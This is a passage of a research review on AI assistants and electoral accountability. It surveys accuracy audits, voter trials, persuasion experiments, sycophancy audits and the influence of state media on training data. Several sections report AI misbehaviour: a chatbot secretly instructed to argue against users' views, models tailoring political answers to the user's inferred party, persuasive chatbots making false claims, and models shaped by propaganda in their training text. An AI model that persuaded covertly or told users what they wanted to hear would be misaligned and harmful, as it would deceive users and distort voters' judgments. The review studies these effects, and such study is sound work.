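Some of the errors Forum AI found in its audit could affect how voters judge a government. Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65 to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all exaggerated how much more childcare costs in the United States than elsewhere. Overstating a problem can lead voters to punish officials too harshly, and inaccurate comparisons with other places deprive voters of one of the best ways to tell poor performance from bad luck.

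These examples do not give a false-alarm rate, because Forum AI did not start with a set of governments known to have performed well. None of the audits measures a catch rate either, which would require a list of real failures, such as those in Brazil's audit reports, and a count of how many an assistant mentions when someone asks about the mayor. An assistant could describe the mayor's career, her opponents and her plans for the new bridge without error, leave out the engineer's warning, and still get a perfect accuracy score. The EBU's graders did mark answers down for missing context, but they were judging whether a reader could understand the answer, not checking it against a list of failures.

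## Trials in which voters used chatbots

Audits can show whether an assistant's answers are right, but not what voters do with them. To study that, several research teams have randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot and others to use a different source or none. In most of these trials, the researchers measured what people learned, and in a few they also asked how people voted.

### Chatbots compared with web search

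*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial comparing chatbots with search engines, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The 1,147 UK residents in the trial first rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

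Doing the research made people believe true claims more and false claims less, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The margin of error is wide, so people could have learned anywhere from roughly a third less to 50% more from chatbots than from search engines. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search engine users.

The institute's summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, reports 2,858 participants, but 1,711 of them were in a separate study in which everyone used GPT-4o. Some used versions instructed to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. They learned about as much as people who used the standard version. The persuasive version could still have persuaded people. It argued for a side picked at random, so it would have pushed some people towards the truth and others away from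 it, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in two American experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but on most measures they did no better than people who used Google. Both studies compared tools that have since become more alike. The chatbots in the British trial could not search the web, but most chatbots now can, and search engines now often put an AI summary above their results.

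### Chatbots with a fixed set of sources

Other researchers have built chatbots that answer only from trusted documents. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested one before California's November 2024 election. The chatbot, also called BallotBot, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from the state's official voter guide. The study assigned each of 1,463 Californians to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half used BallotBot to answer a quiz about their measure, and half used the guide itself.

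BallotBot users and guide readers did equally well on basic questions, whose answers appear on the guide's first pages. On harder questions, which required reading further, BallotBot users got 89% right and guide readers 76%. BallotBot users also gave fewer confident wrong answers, which Ash and colleagues describe as a fall in overconfidence. But that may be only because they gave fewer wrong answers overall. Wrong answers to the harder questions fell by 13.7 percentage points and confident wrong answers by 13.6, so BallotBot may not have made people any better at judging what they knew.

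BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or how they said they had voted. Its estimated effect on "yes" votes ranged from 1 point for the minimum wage measure to 9 points for the criminal penalties measure, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points. Only about 240 people per measure reported their vote, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Opposite effects could also have cancelled out in the average, if BallotBot helped some people see that they support rent control and others see that they oppose it.

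A trial in California and Texas came closer to measuring whether a chatbot helps people vote in line with their own views. It included 2,474 eligible voters before the 2024 general election, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). Some used a chatbot that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site about American elections, and others used whatever source they preferred. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that chatbot users chose candidates closer to their own policy views, expressed less hostility towards the other party, and were more likely to say they intended to vote.

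Participants rated the Ballotpedia chatbot as accurate and unbiased, but their ratings are weaker evidence than a test of their knowledge. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a German chatbot that helps voters compare parties. People who already liked AI reported learning more from it. They may have learned more, or they may just have judged the chatbot more favorably.

A similar chatbot for young Americans did improve measured knowledge. It answered from party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and focused on the issues each user cared about. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who did not identify with a party. Their knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by 4 points on others. The preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications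 Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), reports weaker effects on opinions of the parties and voting plans.

Semra Sevi, one of the researchers, suggested that American politics may be so polarised that young people did not want to join either side. Alternatively, the chatbot may have drawn some users towards the Democrats and others towards the Republicans, which would also leave the average unchanged.

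### Learning that fades

When Ash and colleagues tested people again about a week later, without the guide or the chatbot, the two groups scored the same. One likely reason is that many participants had used BallotBot to look up answers rather than to learn about the measure. Participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, and about a third of the messages they sent were questions copied and pasted from the quiz.

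Forgetting matters less if voters can ask the chatbot again when they fill in their ballots. But only about one in seven BallotBot users opened it again during that week, even though the researchers sent everyone a reminder. Those who did scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than those who didn't, perhaps because they were more interested to begin with.

The gains from a fact-checking chatbot faded too. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed real photographs, some with false captions, to about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. One photograph of a 2020 parade for Donald Trump in Ohio had a caption about Amish voters registering in Pennsylvania in 2024. Some participants used a chatbot, running on Llama 3.1 70B, that took them through the steps of checking a picture before giving its verdict. Others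 received links, a written explanation or no help.

Immediately afterwards, chatbot users were the best at telling true captions from false ones, but they outperformed people who had no help by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later the advantage was gone. Jaidka and colleagues think a friendly, thorough conversation leads people to trust the chatbot's verdict without learning how to check for themselves.

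In an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India, those who received political information from a chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at spotting misinformation.

### An election in Benin

Most of these trials required participants to use the chatbot for a set task. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, registered a trial closer to everyday use. They planned to recruit about 3,000 students at two public universities in Benin around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. A third would get no chatbot, a third would get free access to a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and a third would get that chatbot and a fact-checking one. Quizzes with prizes would encourage students to use the chatbots, but students could ask about anything and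 didn't have to use them at all.

Only 32% of people in Benin have internet access, and mobile data is expensive, so a chatbot might add more to what voters know there than in California. The researchers planned to measure knowledge of current events, opinions of the candidates, turnout and choice of candidate. The registry listed the trial as ongoing, with an end date of June 2027. Students with and without chatbot access attend the same universities, so news from the chatbots could spread between them and make the effect look smaller than it is.

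### Chatbots told to persuade

Chatbots that argue for a candidate can change how people plan to vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Particle News reported an effect of around ten percentage points on opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

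Chatbots persuaded people more when they gave facts and evidence about policy than when they talked about the candidates' personalities. But some of their factual claims were false, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The amount of information also seems to explain why chatbots can beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against opponents including professional canvassers and champion debaters, and the AI was reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

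In all these experiments, people had a conversation that the researchers had arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for a month. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

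From 5 August to 28 September 2026, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, and only when the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

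| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, if the policy were on a ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

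The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. This low exposure only partly explains why the covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Even among people who did receive the covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

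Timing also made the open conversation look stronger. People gave their opinions right after it, but some had last seen the covert argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues dropped a follow-up survey that would have shown how long each effect lasted. The effects that Lin and colleagues measured faded to roughly a third of their original size. If the 21-point shift had faded as much, about 7 points would have remained.

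The study suggests that a company would struggle to change many votes by slipping arguments into unrelated conversations. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. They knew when they agreed to take part that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which people saw a warning before a persuasive conversation.

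A voter who asks why a bridge collapsed has already raised the subject, so an assistant biased in the mayor's favour would not have to steer the conversation there. In an earlier test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. Among 2,922 people, the favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income. The effect was still 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later.

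A chatbot that argues for the mayor can win her votes whether or not she maintained the bridge, so these effects are not evidence that chatbots help voters hold governments to account.

### What people ask outside experiments

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with AI assistants. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used AI models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Zu counted even requests for help with an official form as political, but political messages appeared in only 3.3% of conversations on a free ChatGPT service and 3.9% on a site for comparing models. The figure was 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share publicly.

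About 65% of political messages were requests for information or an explanation, and another 25% were requests for help with writing or documents. Only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. On the free ChatGPT service, just under 5% of political conversations were about elections and voting, while policy and government services each accounted for about 19%.

Zu's collections do not represent all users, and the classification labelled messages political too readily. When people checked a sample by hand, they judged that 23% of the messages labelled political were not political. But more recent figures from Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, also suggest that few people ask about elections. In 250,000 American conversations with Claude from 21 to 27 September 2026, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation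 on how to vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people get information from Claude, not recommendations, and that they look for more information near elections.

Even a small share of ChatGPT messages can add up to many conversations, since users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu cites. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme, while messages from other countries did not. An assistant's tendency to agree with users may most affect those who state a view.

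The published categories do not show how often people ask whether an official has done a good job. The Los Angeles voter described in The Philadelphia Inquirer asked Claude how to stop a Republican, not how well the incumbent mayor had governed.

### No measure of blame

The table shows the main outcomes that each trial measured or, in Benin, planned to measure.

| Trial | Knowledge | Attribution of a failure | Opinion of incumbents | Vote |
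|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and web search in the UK | Claims about four issues | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT and Google in the US | Crime rates and vaccine safety | No | No | No |
| BallotBot | Three ballot measures | No | No | Reported turnout and choice |
| Ballotpedia chatbot | No | No | No | Intended turnout, and fit between candidates and the voter's views |
| Voting advice for under-35s | Party positions | No | Parties only | Intended vote |
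| Fact-checking in three countries | False captions | No | No | No |
| Students in Benin | Current events | No | Opinions of candidates | Turnout and choice |
| Chatbots arguing for candidates | No | No | Support for candidates, some in office | Intended vote |
| Covert and open argument | No | No | No | Support for a policy |

None of these trials asked people whom they blamed for a real government failure. *The power of conversation* (Greene, Balogh and Luxton, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people question an AI tool about the European Parliament, but it measures knowledge, trust and people's confidence in their ability to take part in politics.

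Lin and colleagues measured support for some candidates who were in office, since Harris was vice-president and Mark Carney was prime minister of Canada. But the researchers chose which side each chatbot would take, so the results show how well it argued, not whether voters responded to the candidate's record.

Taylor and Richey's experiment on crime rates came closest to testing whether chatbots help voters notice how a government is performing, because voters who learn that crime has risen have a reason to question the people in charge of the police. But the experiment measured what people learned about crime and did not measure whether they connected it to any official. The pandemic experiments showed that people who accept the same facts can still disagree about whom to blame.

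## Whether assistants would strengthen or weaken accountability

No trial has measured how AI assistants affect whom voters blame, so the arguments for and against assistants rest on evidence about individual steps, such as what assistants can find or how they affect newspapers' income. The example of the mayor and her bridge makes these steps comparable because it shows how a change in the accuracy of news would change which mayors lose office.

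### What inaccurate news does to elections

In the example, half of all mayors are good. Failures occur in 20% of terms under a good mayor and 60% under a bad one. Voters replace a mayor when her chance of being good falls below 0.35, which is the challenger's chance. The example also assumes that voters know only what one news source reports and how accurate that source is.

If the source catches 90% of failures and raises no false alarms, it reports a failure in 54% of terms under a bad mayor (0.6 × 0.9) and 18% under a good one (0.2 × 0.9). After such a report, the mayor has a 25% chance of being good, so voters remove her.

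| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that she is good, after a report | Bad mayors removed | Good mayors removed | Good mayors after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.25 | 54% | 18% | 53.6% |
| 40% | 0% | 0.25 | 24% | 8% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.354 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If newspapers close and the catch rate falls to 40%, voters still respond correctly to every report they get. But 30 more bad mayors in every 100 keep their jobs, and more than half of the improvement in the quality of mayors disappears. The threat to a careless mayor also weakens, because if a bridge collapses through her neglect, the chance that voters never learn of the failure rises from 10% to 60%.

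False alarms weaken accountability by making reports a poorer guide to whether a mayor is good. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the source reports a failure in 62% of terms under a bad mayor and 34% under a good one. A mayor who faces a report then has a 0.354 chance of being good (0.34 ÷ 0.96), just above the challenger's 0.35, so sensible voters stop acting on reports. Voters who trusted the source completely would throw out nearly half of all mayors and end up with slightly fewer good ones than if they had ignored the news.

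Real voters start from different beliefs, so their response would fade gradually rather than stop at one point. With the example's numbers, though, a report is worth acting on only if the false-alarm rate is below about a fifth of the catch rate. The limit is 19% when the source catches 90% of failures, but only 8% when it catches 40%. A source that catches fewer failures because it has lost reporting must therefore also raise fewer false alarms to remain useful.

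### Easier access to the public record

Assistants would strengthen accountability, the argument goes, because facts about an official's record are often public but hard to find, and an assistant can find them in seconds. It can also explain which official holds which powers and compare the results with those in other places. Voters who learn this would then reward or punish the right person.

Assistants can make information easier to find, as the Cambridge woman with the broken streetlight found. But they don't always help much, since people in the British trial learned about as much from a search engine. BallotBot's advantage was finding answers deep inside the voter guide. Audit reports and council minutes are also long, so an assistant may help most there, if someone has put them online.

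Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that people with little education or interest in politics would have gained most from an AI model's voting advice. They told Gemini 3 Flash where 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election stood on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them, and had it recommend a party to each person. For a slim majority, the recommended party was closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It was further away for just over 10%.

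However, these voters never asked Gemini anything. The Reuters Institute found that people with little interest in news are much less likely to use chatbots for it, so the people who would gain most may seldom ask. Gemini also recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did. The test was about policy, and a voter can find a party that shares his views on immigration without learning whether it governed well.

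Explaining who holds which powers is hard, because practical control may depend on a budget dispute that nobody wrote about. Assistants also know less about local politics than national politics. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) describes a test by the Dutch data protection authority before the March 2026 municipal elections, in which chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Even a correct explanation may not change any votes, as in Uganda, and the Boston experiment suggests that people may accept a misleading one.

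Comparing places looks more promising. The letters in Chile changed votes only when they compared a municipality with the average, and an assistant could make that comparison for any town with published figures. But the researchers chose what voters in Chile saw, and an assistant's user can ask for a more flattering comparison. A supporter of the mayor could ask how the town's roads compare with those of the worst town in the region. For the comparison to help, the assistant would have to pick similar towns itself and explain its choice.

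Voters also may not use what they learn. The Metaketa trials found no clear effect of information on votes, even though voters received the information without any effort. Easier access to facts is therefore a weak reason to expect better accountability, unless the facts concern results that voters care about and an official they can remove.

### AI tools for reporters

Assistants and similar tools could also raise the catch rate by helping reporters find failures. For example, the California nonprofit news organisation CalMatters runs a database called Digital Democracy that covers all 120 members of the state legislature. According to CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy*, the database collects bills, votes, political donations and transcripts of public hearings. A custom AI tool scans these records and suggests stories, which reporters investigate. CalMatters shares both the tips and the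 finished stories with other media in the state.

Reporters using the tool reviewed more than 1 million votes from five years and found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time, according to CalMatters (2024). Legislators were often killing bills by not voting, which spares them from opposing a popular bill on the record. No single document could have revealed this pattern. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* describes bills on fentanyl dealers that had wide support and died in committee without one recorded "no". Killing a bill is not a performance failure, since some bills deserve to die. But abstaining hides who killed it, and counting abstentions shows voters whom to hold responsible.

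Reporters still do much of the investigating. In the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026), CalMatters reporter Ryan Sabalow shows how the database linked the death of a wildfire liability bill to millions of dollars that committee members had received from unions that opposed the bill. The donations do not prove why the members acted as they did, and Sabalow says reporters need sources and behind-the-scenes knowledge to explain such a pattern.

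Digital Democracy makes it easier to read public records, but not to obtain records that officials keep private. Its database would not include an engineer's letter in a city hall filing cabinet, for example. Few towns publish as much as California's legislature does. Charitable foundations fund the project, so its success does not show that local newspapers could pay for something similar. CalMatters has not published evidence that its stories changed how people voted.

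### Failures that nobody asks about

Assistants mostly answer the questions people think to ask, and few people will ask about a bridge inspection unless they already suspect it didn't happen. This is a serious weakness when failures are hidden, but a minor one when they are as visible as a bridge collapse, which people will ask about anyway.

CalMatters ran into the same problem with its own database. Newspack's *How CalMatters drove subscriber and donation growth with their new newsletter* reports that readers wanted to be more involved but found it difficult, even though anyone could look up a legislator online. CalMatters therefore began sending subscribers a weekly email on how their legislators had voted and who had given them money. According to the National Press Foundation, more than 8,300 people subscribed in the first month, and subscribers opened about two-thirds of the emails.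 They are a tiny and probably unusual part of California's electorate, but an assistant could address this problem in a similar way by sending every user in a town the same short notice when an auditor criticises the council.

Unlike private answers, a notice sent to everyone would also help create common knowledge, in which voters know that others have the same information. In Benin and Mexico, information affected votes most where many people received it, though word of mouth may explain part of this pattern.

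### Fewer visits, less income, less reporting

The most serious argument against assistants is that they reduce the reporting they depend on. People who get an answer from an assistant do not visit the news site it came from. The site then earns less from advertising and subscriptions, so it employs fewer reporters, who uncover fewer government failures.

There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to other websites. In early 2026, the researchers Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension and, for a random subset, removed AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. Over two weeks, AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% on searches where they appeared. People who saw the summaries did not report better results or find information more easily. The links inside the summaries made up for little of the loss. *Investigating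 Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed 900 American adults for a month, found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to an AI Overview.

News sites have lost a lot of search traffic, but AI Overviews probably explain only part of the loss. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across the thousands of sites that use its analytics. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites figures showing that AI Overviews appeared on 15% of American searches in mid-2025 and 43% a year later. If each one cuts clicks by 40%, they would have reduced clicks from all searches by about 6% in mid-2025 and 17% in mid-2026. This estimate is rough, since news searches may differ from others and Chartbeat's sites are spread around the world.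 It also leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching.

Small sites have lost the most search traffic. Chartbeat found that it fell by 60% over two years for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and by 22% for those with more than 100,000. Chatbots sent less than 1% of all page views, far too few to replace the loss. If a small site is a town's only news site, its decline matters more for accountability than a similar loss at a national paper, because nobody else is covering the council.

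It is less clear whether lost search traffic has reduced income. Total page views at Chartbeat's sites fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025, as more readers arrived through emails and apps or moved from one article to another. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, reports a larger fall of 37% in visits to the top 50 American news sites between July 2024 and July 2026, though that comparison starts in the middle of a presidential campaign. In the Local Media Consortium's survey, *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (2026), 72% of local publishers said their digital revenue had held steady or grown in 2025. The steepest losses are in print, and assistants did not start that decline. Dudley (2026) cites a forecast that print advertising in American newspapers would fall by 45% in 2026 while their digital advertising grew by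 1.5%.

The number of journalists is falling, but again the cause is uncertain. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* cites official figures showing that employment at American newspapers fell 8% in a year, from 85,700 to 78,800. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found no sign that publishers had cut editorial hiring more than other hiring after ChatGPT appeared. Their main evidence covers large publishers and ends in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so it cannot rule out later cuts at small papers.

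Publishers have struggled to defend themselves. About three-quarters of the top publishers that Zhao and Berman studied told AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Visits to their sites then fell by about 7%, perhaps because chatbots no longer mentioned them. From 31 August 2026, after an order from Britain's competition authority, Google let any site leave AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results. Liu found that almost none did, with AI Overviews still citing, a week later, more than 99.5% of the 14,871 sites Liu checked that had blocked AI crawlers. A site that leaves loses the few clicks it gets from the summaries, which still appear and can cite a competitor instead. The right to leave therefore gives a single publisher little power to demand payment.

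AI answers clearly take visits from websites and may be taking income from small ones, but nobody has yet shown that they have reduced reporting on local government. If they do reduce it, the loss could outweigh the gains from easier access. Suppose newspapers report 90% of failures and 40% of voters hear about each report, so the average voter learns of 36% of failures. If the share reported fell to 40%, then 90% of voters would have to hear about each report to keep the average at 36%. No assistant comes close to that reach for local news. Public audits could fill part of the gap. Brazil's auditors uncovered corruption whether or not a town had a newspaper.

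### Answers that suit the user

An assistant can also fail voters by telling them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put multiple-choice survey questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, 70% to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

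The models' answers shifted more for Republican questioners partly because they started close to the Democratic position and had less room to move toward it. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted, and the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The models may have inferred that the questioner was an academic and tailored their answers to suit.

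Few people announce their party and then request a multiple-choice answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, came closer to ordinary use with 7,500 scripted conversations, in which users revealed their views through small talk before asking a question. The study covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, under a plan registered in July 2026. On whether abortion should be legal, the systems behaved very differently:

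- GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.
- Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else.
- Grok usually declined, but the positions it did take were mostly against abortion, especially with conservative users.
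- Gemma never took a position.

On climate change and Nazism, by contrast, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of who was asking. Grok moved furthest toward the views of climate sceptics.

Neither study asked about an official's record, but the contrast suggests what might happen. An assistant would probably tell everyone the same thing about whether a bridge missed its inspections, because that is a matter of record. But any clear answer about whether the mayor is to blame can look partisan. If assistants adapted only that answer to the user, her admirers and critics would get the same facts but different verdicts, much as partisans in the pandemic experiments reached different verdicts on their own. A verdict that depends only on who is asking contains no information about the mayor, so it cannot make votes depend more on her performance.

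Assistants can also weaken accountability by refusing to judge. To avoid taking sides, an assistant may say that the mayor, the region and the previous council all share responsibility. In the bridge example, an assistant that always left voters believing there was a 40% chance of an outside cause would save every mayor, including those who had ignored an engineer's warning. Doubt is appropriate after a record flood or when the evidence conflicts. But assistants should express less doubt when the records point clearly to one office, and none of these audits tested whether they do.

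### Owners and governments

A newspaper owner can also slant the news, but readers and rivals can see what the paper prints, whereas an assistant's answers are private and can change overnight. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put a fixed set of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They saw both gradual and sudden changes in the answers, some of which coincided with announced updates while others had no known explanation. Most of the changes were mild, and the study could not show that anyone had made them for political reasons.

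Grok offers clearer evidence of an owner's influence. According to Timoneda, the leaders of its developer, xAI, presented it as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke", and by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. The average position hardly changed between the two versions, so a single bias score for each would not have shown the difference.

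These results concern opinions on policy. For an owner who wanted to protect a particular mayor, having the assistant leave out the engineer's warning would be easier and less visible. A test of accuracy alone would not detect the omission. Erikson raises a similar worry about commercial influence, since OpenAI has tested advertisements in ChatGPT, and proposes independent audits of how chatbots give voting advice. In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving such advice.

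Governments can influence assistants without owning or regulating them, by filling the web with text that developers use for training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese training text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64% of documents overall, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

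Waight and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13B, on more of this text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news had a weaker effect. Results from commercial models were consistent with this. When people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries with a language of their own, the less free the press was, the more models tended to favour the government in that language. The comparison between countries cannot prove that state media caused the difference. The main tests used models that are now old, but Waight and colleagues replicated the central results with newer ones.

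Publishers may make the problem worse by trying to protect their work. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. State media also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge. Developers can filter the text they collect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the makers of one European model filtered out Russian state propaganda. Searching the web for each answer may also help, but only if the assistant can reach independent reporting.

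Where the government controls the press, even an assistant biased toward the government could improve accountability, because it may mention failures that no local paper would report. Waight and colleagues compared answers in a country's own language with answers in English, not with coverage in its newspapers. A voter who can read English can also ask again in English.

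## How the question could be tested

To find out whether assistants help or harm accountability, researchers would have to measure whether voters who use one are harder on bad officials and easier on good ones. Most of the methods already exist, but researchers would also need to know which officials had really failed, and to recruit many more participants than most chatbot trials have had.

### Measuring a change in the slope

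If assistants strengthen accountability, the performance slope should be steeper among voters who have one. A standard regression can test this:

Support = a + b·Performance + c·Assistant + d·(Performance × Assistant)

In the simplest version, Support is 1 if a voter backs the incumbent and 0 if not. Performance is 1 if the incumbent has a sound record and 0 if the incumbent is failing. Assistant is 1 if the voter has access to an assistant and 0 if not. The slope b is the difference in support between sound and failing incumbents among voters without an assistant. The assistant's effect on support for failing incumbents is c, and the quantity of interest, d, is how much the assistant changes the slope.

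| | Support for failing incumbents | Support for sound incumbents | Slope | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | 48% | 52% | 4 points | 50% |
| With an assistant | 45.5% | 54.5% | 9 points | 50% |

Here d is 5 points, and the assistant more than doubles the slope. A study of average support would find no effect, because the losses of failing incumbents exactly offset the gains of sound ones.

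Quiz scores would not measure the effect either. A voter can learn the mayor's party, budget and plans without hearing about the skipped inspections, or can learn about the inspections and blame the region. Knowledge could even rise while the slope gets flatter, if an assistant told people so much about disputes between the town and the region that they no longer blamed anyone.

A steeper slope indicates better accountability only if the measure of performance leaves out luck. If researchers judged mayors by flood damage, an assistant that led voters to blame mayors for record floods would make the slope steeper but accountability worse. Audit findings are a safer measure because they concern what officials did with public money. Even with audit findings, incumbents who perform badly may govern different kinds of places from those who perform well. Enríquez and colleagues, who tested the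 Facebook advertisements in Mexico, therefore checked whether other differences between municipalities could explain why the campaign's effect varied with the audit result.

Researchers also need to study many incumbents. The registered trial in Benin, *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, cannot estimate d, no matter how many students take part, because it covers a single presidential election and all the students are judging the same government.

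### How many voters a trial needs

Estimating d takes more people than estimating an average effect, because d is a difference between two differences. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a d of 5 points at the 5% significance level, and support for incumbents is near 50%. They have four groups, since voters with and without an assistant may each have a failing or a sound incumbent. Each group must contain

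(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 3,140 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when support is 50%, and the 4 comes from the four groups, whose random errors add up in d. The total is about 12,500 people. Detecting a 5-point effect on average support would take a quarter as many.

The trial needs more people if researchers give access to whole neighbourhoods, because neighbours tend to vote alike and each extra one adds less information. Intra-cluster correlation measures how alike they are, with 0 meaning no more alike than strangers. With 50 people per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 43,000 people in roughly 870 neighbourhoods. At this correlation, even a very large neighbourhood provides no more information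 than 20 unrelated voters, so the trial would need more than 600 neighbourhoods however many voters each contained.

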